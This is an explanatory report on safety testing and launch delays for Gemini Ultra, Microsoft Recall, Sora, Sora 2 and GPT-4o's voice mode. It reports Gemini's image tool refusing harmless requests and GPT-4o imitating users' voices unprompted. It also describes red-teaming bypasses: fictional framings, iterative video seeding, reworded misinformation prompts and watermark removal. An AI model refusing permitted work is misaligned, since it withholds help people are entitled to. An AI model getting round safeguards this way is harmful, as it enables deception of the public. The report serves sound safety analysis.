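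Google launched Ultra on February 8, 2024, as part of a paid service called Gemini Advanced, and renamed Bard "Gemini" the same day. The launch came 64 days after the announcement, within the period Google had promised. Whether Google delayed Ultra at all depends on when the model was ready.

There is some evidence that Ultra was nearly ready in December. Google had already published test results for it, including a score of 90.0% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. It had also given outside testers a December version that it called "production-ready". But the further training could have improved the model's general quality as well as its safety. Google also launched a phone app and a $19.99 monthly subscription on the same day as Ultra (Hsiao, 2024, *Bard becomes Gemini*). Any of these might have determined the launch date, and Google did not say which it finished last. Announcing the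 model early also had a commercial advantage, since Google could claim that Ultra beat GPT-4 on most benchmarks two months before the public could try it.

### What Google tested

Google described its testing in a technical report, *Gemini* (2023), which it updated for the February launch. A small number of independent groups tested the December version for "a number of weeks". They looked at autonomous replication (the ability that ARC had tested in GPT-4), cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and social harms such as bias. They designed their own tests, and some could turn off part of the safety filtering, but they had no access to the base model. Google's account of this work doesn't name the groups or give their findings, so outsiders can't tell whether they found anything serious or whether Google changed Ultra as a result.

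Google's testing was broad but in places thin. It had 164 employees in 24 countries red-team Gemini Advanced, and they submitted just over 1,400 queries or conversations, about nine each. Google also collected more than 100,000 ratings in its safety evaluations. When it opened the product to more staff, tens of thousands tried it in the first 14 hours. That many casual users will probably find common failures quickly, but they are less likely to find those that take an expert hours to uncover. Outside the company, 170 experienced users and a group of security testers also tried the product.

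The red teaming found that simple tricks could get early versions to give answers that promoted violence, self-harm and dangerous substances, which Google says it corrected in later versions. Ultra still broke Google's content rules in several areas even when testers made little effort to trick it, and did so more often when they tried harder. Google said it was continuing to work on this.

The tests for dangerous capabilities were more reassuring. Ultra could solve some beginner-level hacking exercises but struggled with longer ones, and AI agents running on it were not close to succeeding at most tasks related to copying themselves. Google also judged Ultra unlikely to provide weapons information that would lead to catastrophic harm. It reported most of its safety results in words, without failure rates for the December and February versions, so readers cannot calculate how much safer Ultra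 became in those two months.

### The suspended image generator

On February 22, two weeks after Ultra's launch, Google stopped the Gemini app from generating images of people, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) reported that the app had given users pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and had apparently refused to draw white people.

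In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) blamed the feature's problems on two mistakes. First, Google had tuned it to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not return players of only one ethnicity, but the tuning did not account for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as those about particular historical settings. Second, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

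Ultra almost certainly did not cause the failure, because the feature used a separate image model, Imagen 2, and had launched about a week before Ultra. Raghavan did not say whether Google had tuned Imagen 2 or the way the app passed requests to it, so another Gemini language model may have contributed.

Google's technical report includes safety results for the models' written answers to text, images and video, but none for generated images. For text, Google used a bias test that could detect overcorrection. Scores ranged from −1 for countering stereotypes to 1 for reinforcing them, and the average was close to zero. A similar test of generated images, or a few requests for historical scenes, would probably have exposed the problem.

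Google may have tested the image feature separately. Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned it to avoid violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people, but he described no tests. He promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned but gave no date. Google had publicly spent two months checking one model, but its app also contained another that had launched without an announced delay for checks.

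### Recall's first design

Recall is a Windows feature rather than a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI systems of its day. It takes a screenshot every few seconds and uses AI on the user's own computer to make the screenshots searchable, so a user might find a lost document by describing what was on the screen. The main danger is that someone else could get hold of the archive. Recall is still an informative case because its defects and Microsoft's repairs are public. Researchers could examine the first design, read what Microsoft changed and test the result, which they can rarely do with a chatbot running on a company's servers.

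Microsoft announced Recall on May 20, 2024, as a selling point of its new Copilot+ PCs, which have processors designed for AI. It planned to offer a preview on all of them when they went on sale on June 18. By May 22, privacy regulators were questioning Microsoft about Recall, according to Meyer (2024) in *Privacy regulators quiz Microsoft over Windows’ incoming Recall AI feature*. A critic quoted in CRN's *Microsoft Makes Security, Privacy Changes To Recall Feature For Copilot+ PCs* warned that Recall would make an executive's laptop more attractive to hackers and could expose journalists' sources to oppressive governments.

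In early June, the security researcher Alexander Hagenah released TotalRecall, a tool that extracted information from Recall's database. The database was unencrypted, as iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* later reported. Brinkmann (2024) wrote in *TotalRecall* that Recall was on by default and that users could turn it off only after setting up the computer. Both defects were obvious enough for Microsoft to have found without outside help.

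### The postponements

Microsoft at first tried to keep Recall's release date. On June 7, its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) announced that Recall would be off unless the user turned it on. Recall would also decrypt screenshots only after the user signed in with Windows Hello, which can recognise a face or fingerprint. Microsoft added that it had encrypted the search index, which implies that the index was previously unencrypted.

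Six days later, and five days before the planned launch, Microsoft withdrew the general preview. It said Recall would go first to Windows Insiders, volunteers who try unfinished versions of Windows, "in the coming weeks". It later told them to expect Recall in October, according to Neowin's *Windows 11 Recall feature for Copilot+ PCs won't start public testing until*. On October 31, Microsoft postponed it again, saying it needed more time to deliver the security changes.

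Microsoft released Recall to the first Insiders on November 22, according to its *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024), and to those with AMD and Intel processors on December 6. A wider group of Insiders received it in April 2025. A few weeks later, Microsoft began a month-long general rollout, according to Engadget's *Microsoft's Recall and improved Windows search start rolling out to Copilot+ AI*.

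Recall reached ordinary users about ten months after its planned launch on June 18. Microsoft spent roughly the first five months rebuilding it, and Insiders tested it for the other five. The effect of security work on the date is much clearer here than for GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra. Microsoft had been days from launching, and the computers went on sale on time without Recall, so little else can have been delaying it in June. The cause of the later delay is less clear. In October Microsoft also wanted to "refine the experience", according to Engadget's *Microsoft is rolling out its controversial Recall feature to Windows Insiders*, which could include fixing ordinary faults.

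### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft published Recall's new design in September 2024 in *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture*. The most important change was to process the screenshots in an enclave, a protected area of memory that the rest of Windows can't read. The company told SecurityWeek it had completely overhauled Recall's security.

| | First design | Released version |
|---|---|---|
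| Default setting | On | Off until the user turns it on |
| Stored data | Unencrypted database | Encrypted, with an enclave for processing |
| Opening the archive | No extra sign-in | Windows Hello required |
| Sensitive information | Users could exclude chosen apps and websites | Microsoft also filters out passwords and card numbers |
| Removal | Users could turn it off | Users can uninstall it |

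According to Thurrott's *Recall and Click to Do Launch in Preview for Dev Channel Testers*, the preview also required two existing Windows protections: BitLocker, which encrypts the computer's drive, and Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the machine.

These large changes show both that the delay produced real security work and how unfinished Recall had been in June. Engadget welcomed the improvements but found it worrying that Microsoft had needed "widespread condemnation" to make them.

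### Tests of the released version

Hagenah tested Recall again in 2026 and found that its main security fix worked. He did not break the encryption, and he called the enclave "rock solid". He reported a weakness in a separate program that runs outside the enclave and displays the screenshots. Once the user had signed in, malicious software running under that user's account could collect the decrypted pictures and text from this program without administrator rights. Hagenah also said he could extract some screenshots and delete Recall's data without signing in through Windows Hello.

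He reported the problem to Microsoft on March 6, and the company closed the case on April 3. According to iTnews, Microsoft replied that the behaviour was within Recall's documented security design and therefore not a vulnerability.

Microsoft has a point, because malware running under a user's account can already read files and record the screen. But a screen recorder captures only what appears while it is running, whereas Recall also lets malware steal screenshots of things the user closed long before the infection. Microsoft had also written that the design would restrict malware from "trying to ride along" with a user's sign-in, which is close to what Hagenah demonstrated. His finding looks like a real gap in the protection, though a much narrower one than an unencrypted database.

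There is less evidence about the filter. Microsoft says Recall either blurs card numbers, bank passwords and other personal data or does not store them. GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft's Windows Recall still raises security* (2026) reports that security experts remain unconvinced, but gives no test results showing how often the filter fails. The failure rate matters because anyone who gets into the archive can see whatever the filter missed.

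Some organisations did not rely on the redesign. On April 14, 2025, shortly before the general release, the University of Pennsylvania's security office warned that Recall posed "substantial and unacceptable" security, legal and privacy challenges, and strongly urged the university's administrators to disable it. GeekWire also reports that criminals have written software to steal Recall's screenshots, but gives no figures for successful thefts.

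Recall's limited reach has probably reduced the harm. A year after the general release, fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers could run it, and their users still had to turn it on. In January 2026, Windows Central reported that Microsoft was reconsidering the feature. By October the company was testing a more limited alternative, which TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall* identifies as Context Vault. *Windows 11 tem novo Recall e desta vez não vai espiar nada* (Simões, 2026), apparently about the same tool, reports that it resembles Recall but does not monitor what the user does.

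## Sora: ten months from preview to launch

Unlike Microsoft with Recall, OpenAI never announced a launch date for Sora, its model for generating video from text. It showed Sora to the public on February 15, 2024, as DW's *ChatGPT makers unveil Sora, AI for making short videos* (2024) reported, and launched it 298 days later, on December 9. In *Introducing Sora, our text-to-video model*, OpenAI said it was sharing its research early to get outside feedback. It gave access only to red teamers and some artists, designers and filmmakers, and promised "several important safety steps" before it put Sora into its products.

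OpenAI had not promised a release date for Sora, so the ten months between preview and launch are only arguably a delay. When OpenAI's leaders explained the wait during the year, they always cited safety alongside other reasons.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

In March 2024, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the Wall Street Journal that Sora would come out "definitely this year" and possibly within "a few months" (9to5Google, 2024). *Mira Murati admits election misinformation is a concern* (Hetzner, 2024) reports two obstacles she described in the same interview. Sora was "much, much more expensive" to run than OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, and the company wanted to bring its cost closer to DALL-E's. The second obstacle was misinformation, in a year when countries with over half the world's population were due to vote. Murati said OpenAI would not release anything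 it did not feel confident about when it came to elections.

By September, the model's own shortcomings had become a reason for the delay. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI is Revamping Sora AI Video* that OpenAI was training a new version that it hoped would make longer and better clips quickly. The February model had apparently been far from ready for release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's video AI Sora reportedly gets an upgrade*, it reportedly took more than ten minutes to generate a clip, and the filmmaker Patrick Cederberg had to generate hundreds before he got one he could use.

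On October 31, a Reddit user asked OpenAI's executives whether computing power or safety was holding Sora up. Kevin Weil, the head of product, replied that OpenAI needed to perfect the model, get "safety/impersonation/other things right" and find more computing capacity, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says new AI model is taking a while*. Altman wrote in the same session that the company could not launch as many products in parallel as it wanted to.

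The evidence for the two commercial reasons is good. OpenAI launched Sora Turbo, a new version, and never released the model it had previewed. In *Sora is here* (2024), it called Sora Turbo "significantly faster" but admitted that the videos often had unrealistic physics. Computing power was probably still short on launch day, and finishing the safety work in October would not have added any. OpenAI had to close sign-ups almost at once, and Digital Trends reported that the company had not said when it could reliably reopen them.

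It is harder to judge whether OpenAI delayed Sora because of the US presidential election. The launch came 34 days after the November 5 vote, which fits what Murati had said in March. Waiting until after the vote would have protected the election better than any filter, without any testing. But OpenAI never said it had waited for this reason, and it might not have had a version fit to launch before November.

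Safety work could have added some weeks to the wait, since red teamers were still testing the product in December. It is unlikely to explain most of the ten months, because for much of that time OpenAI was still building the model it eventually launched.

### Who tested Sora

Red teamers first tested a version of Sora in early 2024, without the safeguards planned for the public product. The main round ran from September into December. Testers in nine countries tried successive versions of the product and generated more than 15,000 videos, according to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024). That is enough to find common failures but not very rare ones. OpenAI did not say how many people took part, but it thanked 20 by name, as well as the company Scale AI. It described no red teaming between the two rounds, so the documented testing of the product took up roughly the last third of the ten months.

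The testers found ways around the safeguards. A medical, science-fiction or fantasy setting made Sora more likely to generate sexual content, until OpenAI added further protections. Metaphors and suggestive wording sometimes worked too. In the most instructive method, testers made many videos, picked the most worrying one and used it as the starting material for the next request, which let them reach content that no single prompt would have produced. They also tested Sora's editing tools and found that OpenAI needed stronger filters to stop people from turning harmless uploads into sexual, violent or deceptive videos.

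OpenAI used these findings to adjust its prompt filters, lists of blocked words and classifier thresholds. It did not publish how often the attacks worked before and after the changes, so outsiders know what kinds of faults the testing found but not how far OpenAI reduced them.

The artists used Sora much more than the red teamers did. Over nine months, more than 300 artists in over 60 countries made more than 500,000 requests. Most were presumably trying to make films, not break rules, so their requests were a better guide to what the filters wrongly blocked than to what a determined attacker could do. OpenAI drew on these requests for some of its safety tests. Artists also said that the visible watermark, one of Sora's safeguards, got in the way of their work, so OpenAI decided to let paying users download videos without it.

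### The artists' protest

On November 26, 2024, 13 days before the launch, some of these artists gave the public access to Sora through a page on Hugging Face. In the open letter *DEAR CORPORATE AI OVERLORDS*, Elwes, Akten and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had invited them as early testers, red teamers and creative partners, but was using them for unpaid research and publicity. They objected that hundreds of people were finding bugs for free while OpenAI offered only a few the chance to have a film screened, and that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it.

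OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and that the artists did not have to use the tool or give feedback. It asked them only to use Sora responsibly and keep confidential details private, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). A spokesperson quoted in Goldman's *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (2024) said the artists had helped the company decide which features and safeguards to work on first.

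The protesters' page passed requests to OpenAI's servers, so the model itself did not leak, and OpenAI cut off access for all the artists after three hours. Stability AI could not do this when the parameters of Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022. The incident did little harm, but it supports one of the artists' complaints, and this matters for safety. If testers need the developer's approval before they can show anyone a video, the public will not learn from them what the product gets wrong.

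Tibor Blaho, a developer who examined the protesters' code from the leak, found that it probably used the "turbo" variant of Sora. If so, a version of the launch model was already running 13 days before the launch, and OpenAI could have spent those days on safety, servers or both.

### What OpenAI built

At launch, Sora checked each request at several points. A classifier examined the prompt and any uploaded picture or video, and blocked requests that seemed to break the rules. A language model then rewrote the prompt, removing the names of public figures and replacing references to living artists' styles. While Sora was generating the video, a specially adapted GPT model checked the prompt and uploads together, to catch harmful combinations whose parts seem harmless separately. This check was slow, but it added no delay because users were already waiting for their video. Finally, other classifiers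 examined frames from the finished video and could block it before the user saw it.

OpenAI added further checks to protect children. It compared uploads with a database of known child abuse material and used a new classifier to estimate whether a picture showed someone under 18. It blocked Sora from animating realistic pictures of children. OpenAI also applied stricter limits to sexual or violent content when a written prompt referred to a child.

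OpenAI published accuracy figures for three of these filters:

| Filter | Test material | Caught | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic children in pictures | 4,974 images, 1,589 of them of realistic children | 97.86% | 19% of the images it flagged |
| Nudity and suggestive content | About 200 forbidden samples | 97.59% | Not published |
| Deceptive election content | About 500 AI-generated prompts | 98.23% | 11% of the prompts it flagged |

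Most of the errors in the last column of the first row were drawings of children, which OpenAI's rules allowed. The filter flagged 323 of the 1,050 in the test, but only 36 of 1,370 realistic pictures of adults. (OpenAI seems to have swapped two of the percentages for adults in the system card, but the raw counts are clear.)

The nudity result is less reassuring than it looks. The checks on prompts and uploads caught 97.25% of the samples by themselves, and the checks on finished videos caught only about one more sample. If the second layer had been as good as the first and had failed independently of it, fewer than one in 1,000 samples would have got past both, but about one in 40 did. Samples that got past one layer tended to get past the other too, so adding layers can bring much less protection than their number suggests.

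The election figure has a different weakness, because prompts that an AI system writes for a test are probably easier to recognise than those of a person who keeps rewording a request until it works.

Other safeguards were meant to help people recognise Sora's videos. Each file carried C2PA metadata, a record in an industry-standard format that identifies where a file came from. The metadata helps only if it is still attached and someone checks it, and filming the screen produces a copy without it. By default, videos also had a visible, moving watermark. OpenAI's staff, but not the public, could check a suspicious video with a search tool that recognises Sora's output.

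OpenAI's strongest protection against deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of real people, was to let only a small group of early testers upload pictures or videos of people. Nobody could upload pictures of minors. OpenAI also limited Sora to paying subscribers aged 18 or over, and left out the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. It could have imposed any of these limits in February, but it needed the months of work for the filters, which let it offer the remaining features with less risk.

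### After the first launch

Reviewers complained more about the first Sora's quality than about its dangers, but a press investigation, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, found biased depictions of people. OpenAI replied that it was studying changes to its training data and to users' prompts. The company had already identified the problem in the system card and left it for later. It warned there that overcorrection could be equally harmful, as Google had found with Gemini's images ten months earlier. More time before launch would have helped only if OpenAI had chosen to use it to work on bias.

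The lack of a large scandal is weak evidence that the filters worked. The first Sora made short, silent and often implausible videos for a limited number of subscribers, and most of those subscribers could not upload pictures of people.

### Sora 2 and its app

OpenAI released Sora 2 on September 30, 2025, in a free iPhone app built around a feed of users' videos. The new model added sound and made much more realistic videos. Its most popular feature, at first called "cameo", let users put themselves into videos and decide who else could use their likeness. OpenAI did not announce the model in advance and then hold it back, so there is no gap between preview and launch to count.

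OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) says that outside testers examined the model for violence, sexual content, political persuasion and misuse of people's likeness, among other things. OpenAI did not disclose how many testers there were or how long they worked, so the testing period cannot be compared with the first Sora's. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) says that safety was "built in from the very start".

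Some of the safeguards were stricter than before. Users could not upload videos or realistic pictures of people, except through the consent feature, and OpenAI said it would block written requests for videos of public figures. A reasoning model trained on OpenAI's rules checked finished videos, and other software scanned transcripts of their speech. Every video had a visible watermark at launch.

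To measure these checks, OpenAI took thousands of prompts from red teaming and ran them through a version of Sora 2 that did not refuse. It then measured how often the safeguards blocked unsafe videos and let harmless ones through. Subtracting its results from 100% gives the two error rates:

| Type of content | Unsafe videos missed | Harmless videos blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and gore | 4.9% | 3.0% |
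| Forbidden political persuasion | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Sexual content without a real person's likeness | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| Sexual content with a real person's likeness | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 0.3% | 5.4% |

This test is better than the first Sora's because it uses thousands of prompts, all from red teaming, and covers both kinds of error for every category it includes. But OpenAI gave no figures for non-sexual fakes of real people or for false news, both of which soon caused trouble.

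### Fakes of the living and the dead

Users quickly filled the app with videos of Michael Jackson, Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's television host Mister Rogers doing outlandish things. All three are dead, so they could not consent to a cameo. The block on public figures evidently did not stop the videos, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI restricted them only after the men's estates and an actors' union protested. OpenAI could have foreseen requests for famous dead people without red teaming. It either had not tested for them or had decided to allow them, and if it had decided to allow them, more testing would have changed nothing.

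Copyrighted characters were another early problem. 404 Media described many videos of Pikachu, characters from South Park and The Simpsons, and imitations of well-known films. OpenAI had built a filter against music that imitated existing works or living artists, but it did not cover cartoon characters.

Other people found gaps in categories that OpenAI had tested. RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025) reports that misinformation researchers told the Guardian they could generate scenes of mass shootings and bomb scares. Users shared ways around the limits on sexual content, and a civil rights group documented racist, homophobic and misogynistic videos. Some failures were certain on OpenAI's own figures, because its filter blocked 95% of violent videos and the free app had a million downloads in its first five days.

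In November 2025, the advocacy group Public Citizen asked OpenAI to withdraw Sora 2, arguing that the company had rushed the release to get ahead of competitors. OpenAI has not said how long it tested the model, so the charge is hard to check. The failures could reflect a rushed launch or a deliberate choice to launch with loose rules and tighten them after complaints.

### NewsGuard's test

The clearest outside measurement came from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. *OpenAI's Sora* (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025) describes how two NewsGuard analysts tried to make Sora 2 illustrate 20 false claims on October 14, 2025. They took the most recent claims from NewsGuard's database, all of which had spread online in the preceding three weeks, and left out six about named public officials because Sora was supposed to refuse those. They entered each claim as a plain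 statement. If Sora refused, they tried up to two other wordings, such as replacing "ICE agent" with "immigration official".

Sora produced videos for 16 of the 20 claims, 11 of them at the first attempt. Most looked like news broadcasts. Five of the claims came from Russian influence operations, and Sora made videos for all five, including three about fraud in Moldova's elections. The four claims it refused were about a painkiller and autism, COVID-19 vaccines and cancer, the National Guard pepper-spraying protesters, and an attack on a British synagogue. Rubinson and Chomnalez could not tell why it refused these and not the others.

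Because the test used only twenty claims, the true rate for similar claims and equally persistent users could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. The test also did not compare Sora 2 with the first Sora or another company's product, so it cannot show whether Sora 2 was unusually easy to misuse. Even the low end of the range is far from the results in OpenAI's tables, probably in part because the two organisations tested different things. A classifier can detect blood or nudity from the video alone, but detecting a false news report also requires information about that week's events.

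The Moldovan videos are harder to excuse because OpenAI had already built a filter for deceptive election content for the first Sora and measured it at 98%. It published no such figure for Sora 2, which failed on all three election claims that NewsGuard tried.

NewsGuard also tested two other safeguards, the block on public figures and the watermark. Sora rejected prompts that named Volodymyr Zelensky, but on October 10 it produced videos of someone resembling him when the analysts asked for "Ukraine's wartime chief". The same request failed on October 15 and 16, so OpenAI may have fixed the problem within days. Similar descriptions of Donald Trump and Elon Musk did not work. A free online tool removed the watermark in about four minutes and left only a slight blur. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the metadata and the internal search tools, but did not answer NewsGuard's question about how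 easily people could remove the watermark.

NewsGuard found three Sora videos of police pepper-spraying protesters that drew millions of views, and many viewers seemed to think they were real even though the watermark was still on them. Chatbots were little help in checking whether a video was real. In a later NewsGuard test, ChatGPT failed to identify 92.5% of Sora videos as AI-generated, according to The Decoder, even though OpenAI made both products.

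### The end of Sora

OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026 that it would shut Sora down. It closed the app and website on April 26 and scheduled the service that let other companies build on the model to close on September 24, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026*. The Sora 2 app was open for less than seven months, compared with the ten months between the first Sora's preview and launch.

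An OpenAI spokesperson attributed the shutdown to focus and growing demand for computing power, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, and said the research team would go on to simulate the physical world for robotics. The company did not give safety as a reason. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) also reported that Sora used a great deal of computing power while OpenAI was prioritizing business products. The cost that Murati had named as an obstacle in March 2024 thus remained a problem after the launch and contributed to the shutdown.

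Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that the shutdown also ended a partnership with Disney, which had agreed to license characters such as Mickey Mouse for use in Sora and to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI. Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, reported that OpenAI had also dropped its plans for video generation inside ChatGPT. Civil-society groups complained that people harmed by Sora's videos still had no redress. Closing the app could not remove the copies users had already posted elsewhere.

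## ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode

On May 13, 2024, while Sora was still months from launch, OpenAI announced GPT-4o and demonstrated a new voice feature, Advanced Voice Mode, that was not ready for release. Unlike with Sora, the company told users roughly when to expect it. Axios (2024) reported that the assistant sang, helped a nervous user calm down before a speech and read stories dramatically. OpenAI launched the text version of GPT-4o that month, and Advanced Voice Mode reached its first users on July 30.

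ChatGPT could already talk, but according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) it needed three models to do so. One transcribed the user's speech, another wrote an answer and a third read the answer aloud. GPT-4o does all three steps itself and replies in about a third of a second on average. The speed makes conversations more natural, but a model that processes the sound of a voice may also be able to recognise the speaker, guess at their background or copy their voice. The language model in the older system received only a transcript, so it could not recognise or copy a voice.

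### One more month

Many users thought they already had the new voice mode, because the app offered the old one alongside the new model. *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet* (Willison, 2024) records the notice that OpenAI added to its iPhone app on May 16 to correct this. In the notice, OpenAI promised ChatGPT Plus subscribers an alpha, or early trial, "in the coming weeks".

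On June 25, OpenAI announced that it had planned to start the alpha with a small group of subscribers in late June but needed another month. OpenAI said it needed the time to improve the model's ability to "detect and refuse certain content", work on the user experience, and prepare its infrastructure to serve millions of people in real time. 9to5Google's *ChatGPT’s upgraded Voice Mode is being delayed* includes the full statement.

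The alpha began on July 30, in line with OpenAI's revised schedule, 78 days after the demonstration and about a month later than first planned. OpenAI said it planned to give all Plus users access in the fall, depending on safety and reliability. It also postponed video and screen sharing, which it had demonstrated in May, and gave no date for them. The notice in the app had not mentioned June, so the evidence for the original date is OpenAI's own statement.

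The three reasons do not explain the delay equally well. A shortage of capacity for millions of users could hardly have delayed a trial with a small group, though it was a good reason to expand access slowly afterwards. Work on refusals or the user experience could have taken the extra month, but OpenAI has not disclosed how it divided the time between them.

Outside red teaming probably took up little of the one-month delay. The red teamers started two months before the demonstration and, by the dates in the *GPT-4o System Card*, finished at about the time OpenAI announced the delay. When the alpha began, OpenAI wrote that it had been working on safety and quality since the demonstration, and then mentioned its 100 or more outside red teamers, VentureBeat reported. Readers could easily take this to mean that the red teamers had tested the product during the delay. OpenAI may have spent July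 fixing the problems they found, which would also have been safety work, but it published no dates for the fixes.

A dispute over one of the voices, Sky, complicated the launch. The actress Scarlett Johansson, who had refused to lend OpenAI her voice, complained that Sky sounded like her, and OpenAI withdrew it in May. iClarified's *OpenAI Starts Rolling Out 'Advanced Voice Mode' to ChatGPT Plus Users* blamed the delay partly on her complaint. OpenAI did not mention the complaint in its June statement, and it is not obvious why withdrawing one voice would have taken until the end of July.

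### Four rounds of outside testing

The red teamers came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages, though they may not have tested the model equally well in all of them. Ten people took part in the first phase, in which each conversation was a single request and answer. The next two phases involved more people and included longer conversations. In the fourth phase, 65 people talked to near-final versions in real time through the iPhone app. Earlier testers had used an internal tool, so the fourth phase was the only one in which outsiders tried the product much as customers would.

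OpenAI also ran automatic tests. It converted its large existing collections of written test prompts into speech with its voice generator, Voice Engine. It then played the recordings to GPT-4o and, in most tests, scored a transcript of the answer. This made it easy to run many tests, but the recordings lacked coughs, interruptions and background noise.

OpenAI reported anecdotal evidence that the model's safeguards were less reliable when there was background noise or echo, when the sound quality was poor, or when someone interrupted the model while it was speaking, all of which happen in real use. The company gave no failure rates and listed this among the problems for which its safeguards were "nascent or still in development". It launched the alpha anyway, which is easier to defend for a small trial than for a general release.

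### Copying the user's voice

In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI published a recording in which the model shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice similar to the red teamer's. The company linked some of these incidents to very short, often inaudible messages, which a cough or background noise can produce. Someone could also use this ability deliberately, for example to fake a call from a relative.

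OpenAI used two safeguards to keep the model from speaking in other voices. In post-training, it taught the model to use only the preset voice chosen for the conversation. The alpha had four preset voices, which the company created with actors. A separate classifier checks the audio as the model produces it and cuts the model off if the voice does not match.

In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught 100% of "meaningful" deviations from the preset voice. Its alarms were correct 96% of the time in English and 95% in other languages. OpenAI warned that people speaking languages other than English might have their conversations cut off unnecessarily. OpenAI did not give the number of recordings in the test or define "meaningful", so the 100% figure is hard to interpret. The model could still start to imitate someone, and the protection depended on the classifier stopping it in time.

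### Identifying and judging speakers

A model that recognises voices could help someone find out who is speaking in a private recording. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to identify people by voice, including celebrities, but to still identify famous quotations. If someone recites the opening of the Gettysburg Address, the model may name Abraham Lincoln as the source.

OpenAI also trained the model to refuse questions about traits that no one can judge from a speaker's voice, such as intelligence or religion. A listener can plausibly judge an accent, so the model was supposed to answer questions about accents cautiously, for example by saying that the speaker sounds British.

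| Test | Early version | Launch version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify someone by voice | 83% | 98% |
| Identifies the speaker of a famous quotation | 70% | 83% |
| Responds correctly to questions about a speaker's traits | 60% | 84% |

These figures are more informative than most of those OpenAI published for GPT-4, because they compare two versions of the same model. The share of forbidden identifications fell from 17% to 2%, and the model also became less likely to refuse permitted ones. It still answered about one in six questions about personal traits incorrectly. OpenAI did not date the early version, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came during the extra month.

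OpenAI also tested whether GPT-4o treated people differently because of how they spoke. It used 27 voice samples of English speakers from many countries and compared the results with those for its own preset voices. The model did marginally worse on general knowledge and common sense with the varied voices, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its refusals did not vary noticeably. OpenAI had not yet run the same comparison for accents in other languages.

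### Songs, forbidden requests and persuasion

The assistant no longer sang, which was the most visible change since May. To prevent it from reproducing copyrighted recordings, OpenAI trained it to refuse requests for them, adapted some text filters to conversations, and built new filters to detect and block music. For the alpha, OpenAI also instructed the model not to sing, which probably protected the company better than an untested music filter would have. OpenAI gave no success rates for any of these measures.

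For other forbidden requests, such as asking how to commit a crime, OpenAI relied partly on the refusals it had already taught the model in text. These carried over well to speech. On its converted test prompts, 99% of written answers and almost 100% of spoken ones were safe. The model wrongly refused about 11% of harmless requests in writing and 9% in speech. Moderation software also checked transcripts of both sides of the conversation and blocked the most serious content. It blocked erotic or violent requests based on the user's words. Transcripts do not capture tone or sound effects, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had not designed its measures against erotic and violent speech to cover them.

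OpenAI measured persuasion in an experiment with more than 3,800 people in US states without close Senate races. Participants listened to a political audio clip voiced by GPT-4o or a human, or had a conversation with one of them. The AI clips shifted opinions 78% as much as the human clips, and the AI conversations shifted them 65% as much as the human conversations. A week later, the effects of the AI clips and AI conversations were within one percentage point of zero. OpenAI rated the voice a low risk for persuasion and described no safeguard specifically against persuasive speech.

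The experiment is good evidence about political messages heard once, but it does not cover every way a voice might influence someone. Red teamers got the model to repeat false information and make up conspiracy theories, and some worried that an emotional delivery would make these more convincing. Some early users spoke to the model as if they had bonded with it, saying things like "This is our last day together." OpenAI judged these examples harmless but said it needed to study how such attachments develop over longer periods, which an extra month of testing before launch could not have shown.

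### One week for the text version

OpenAI had been in more of a hurry with the text version of the same model. In July 2024, the Washington Post, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, reported that the company had fitted GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risks into one week. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressured to meet a May launch date. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a party for the product before the tests began.

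Both sides agree that the tests were given a week. A representative of the team responsible for them told the newspaper that this was enough time to complete them, though he admitted that the schedule was "squeezed". The team had held rehearsals and had human evaluators ready in several cities. In April, it had also agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a sensible precaution, but it also protected the launch date, since OpenAI would still have released a model in May after a bad result.

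OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. She also said it would allow more time in future. Her defence is consistent with the criticism, because OpenAI delayed the voice feature to work on imitation, identification and forbidden speech, but rushed through tests in a week of whether GPT-4o could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons or operate by itself.

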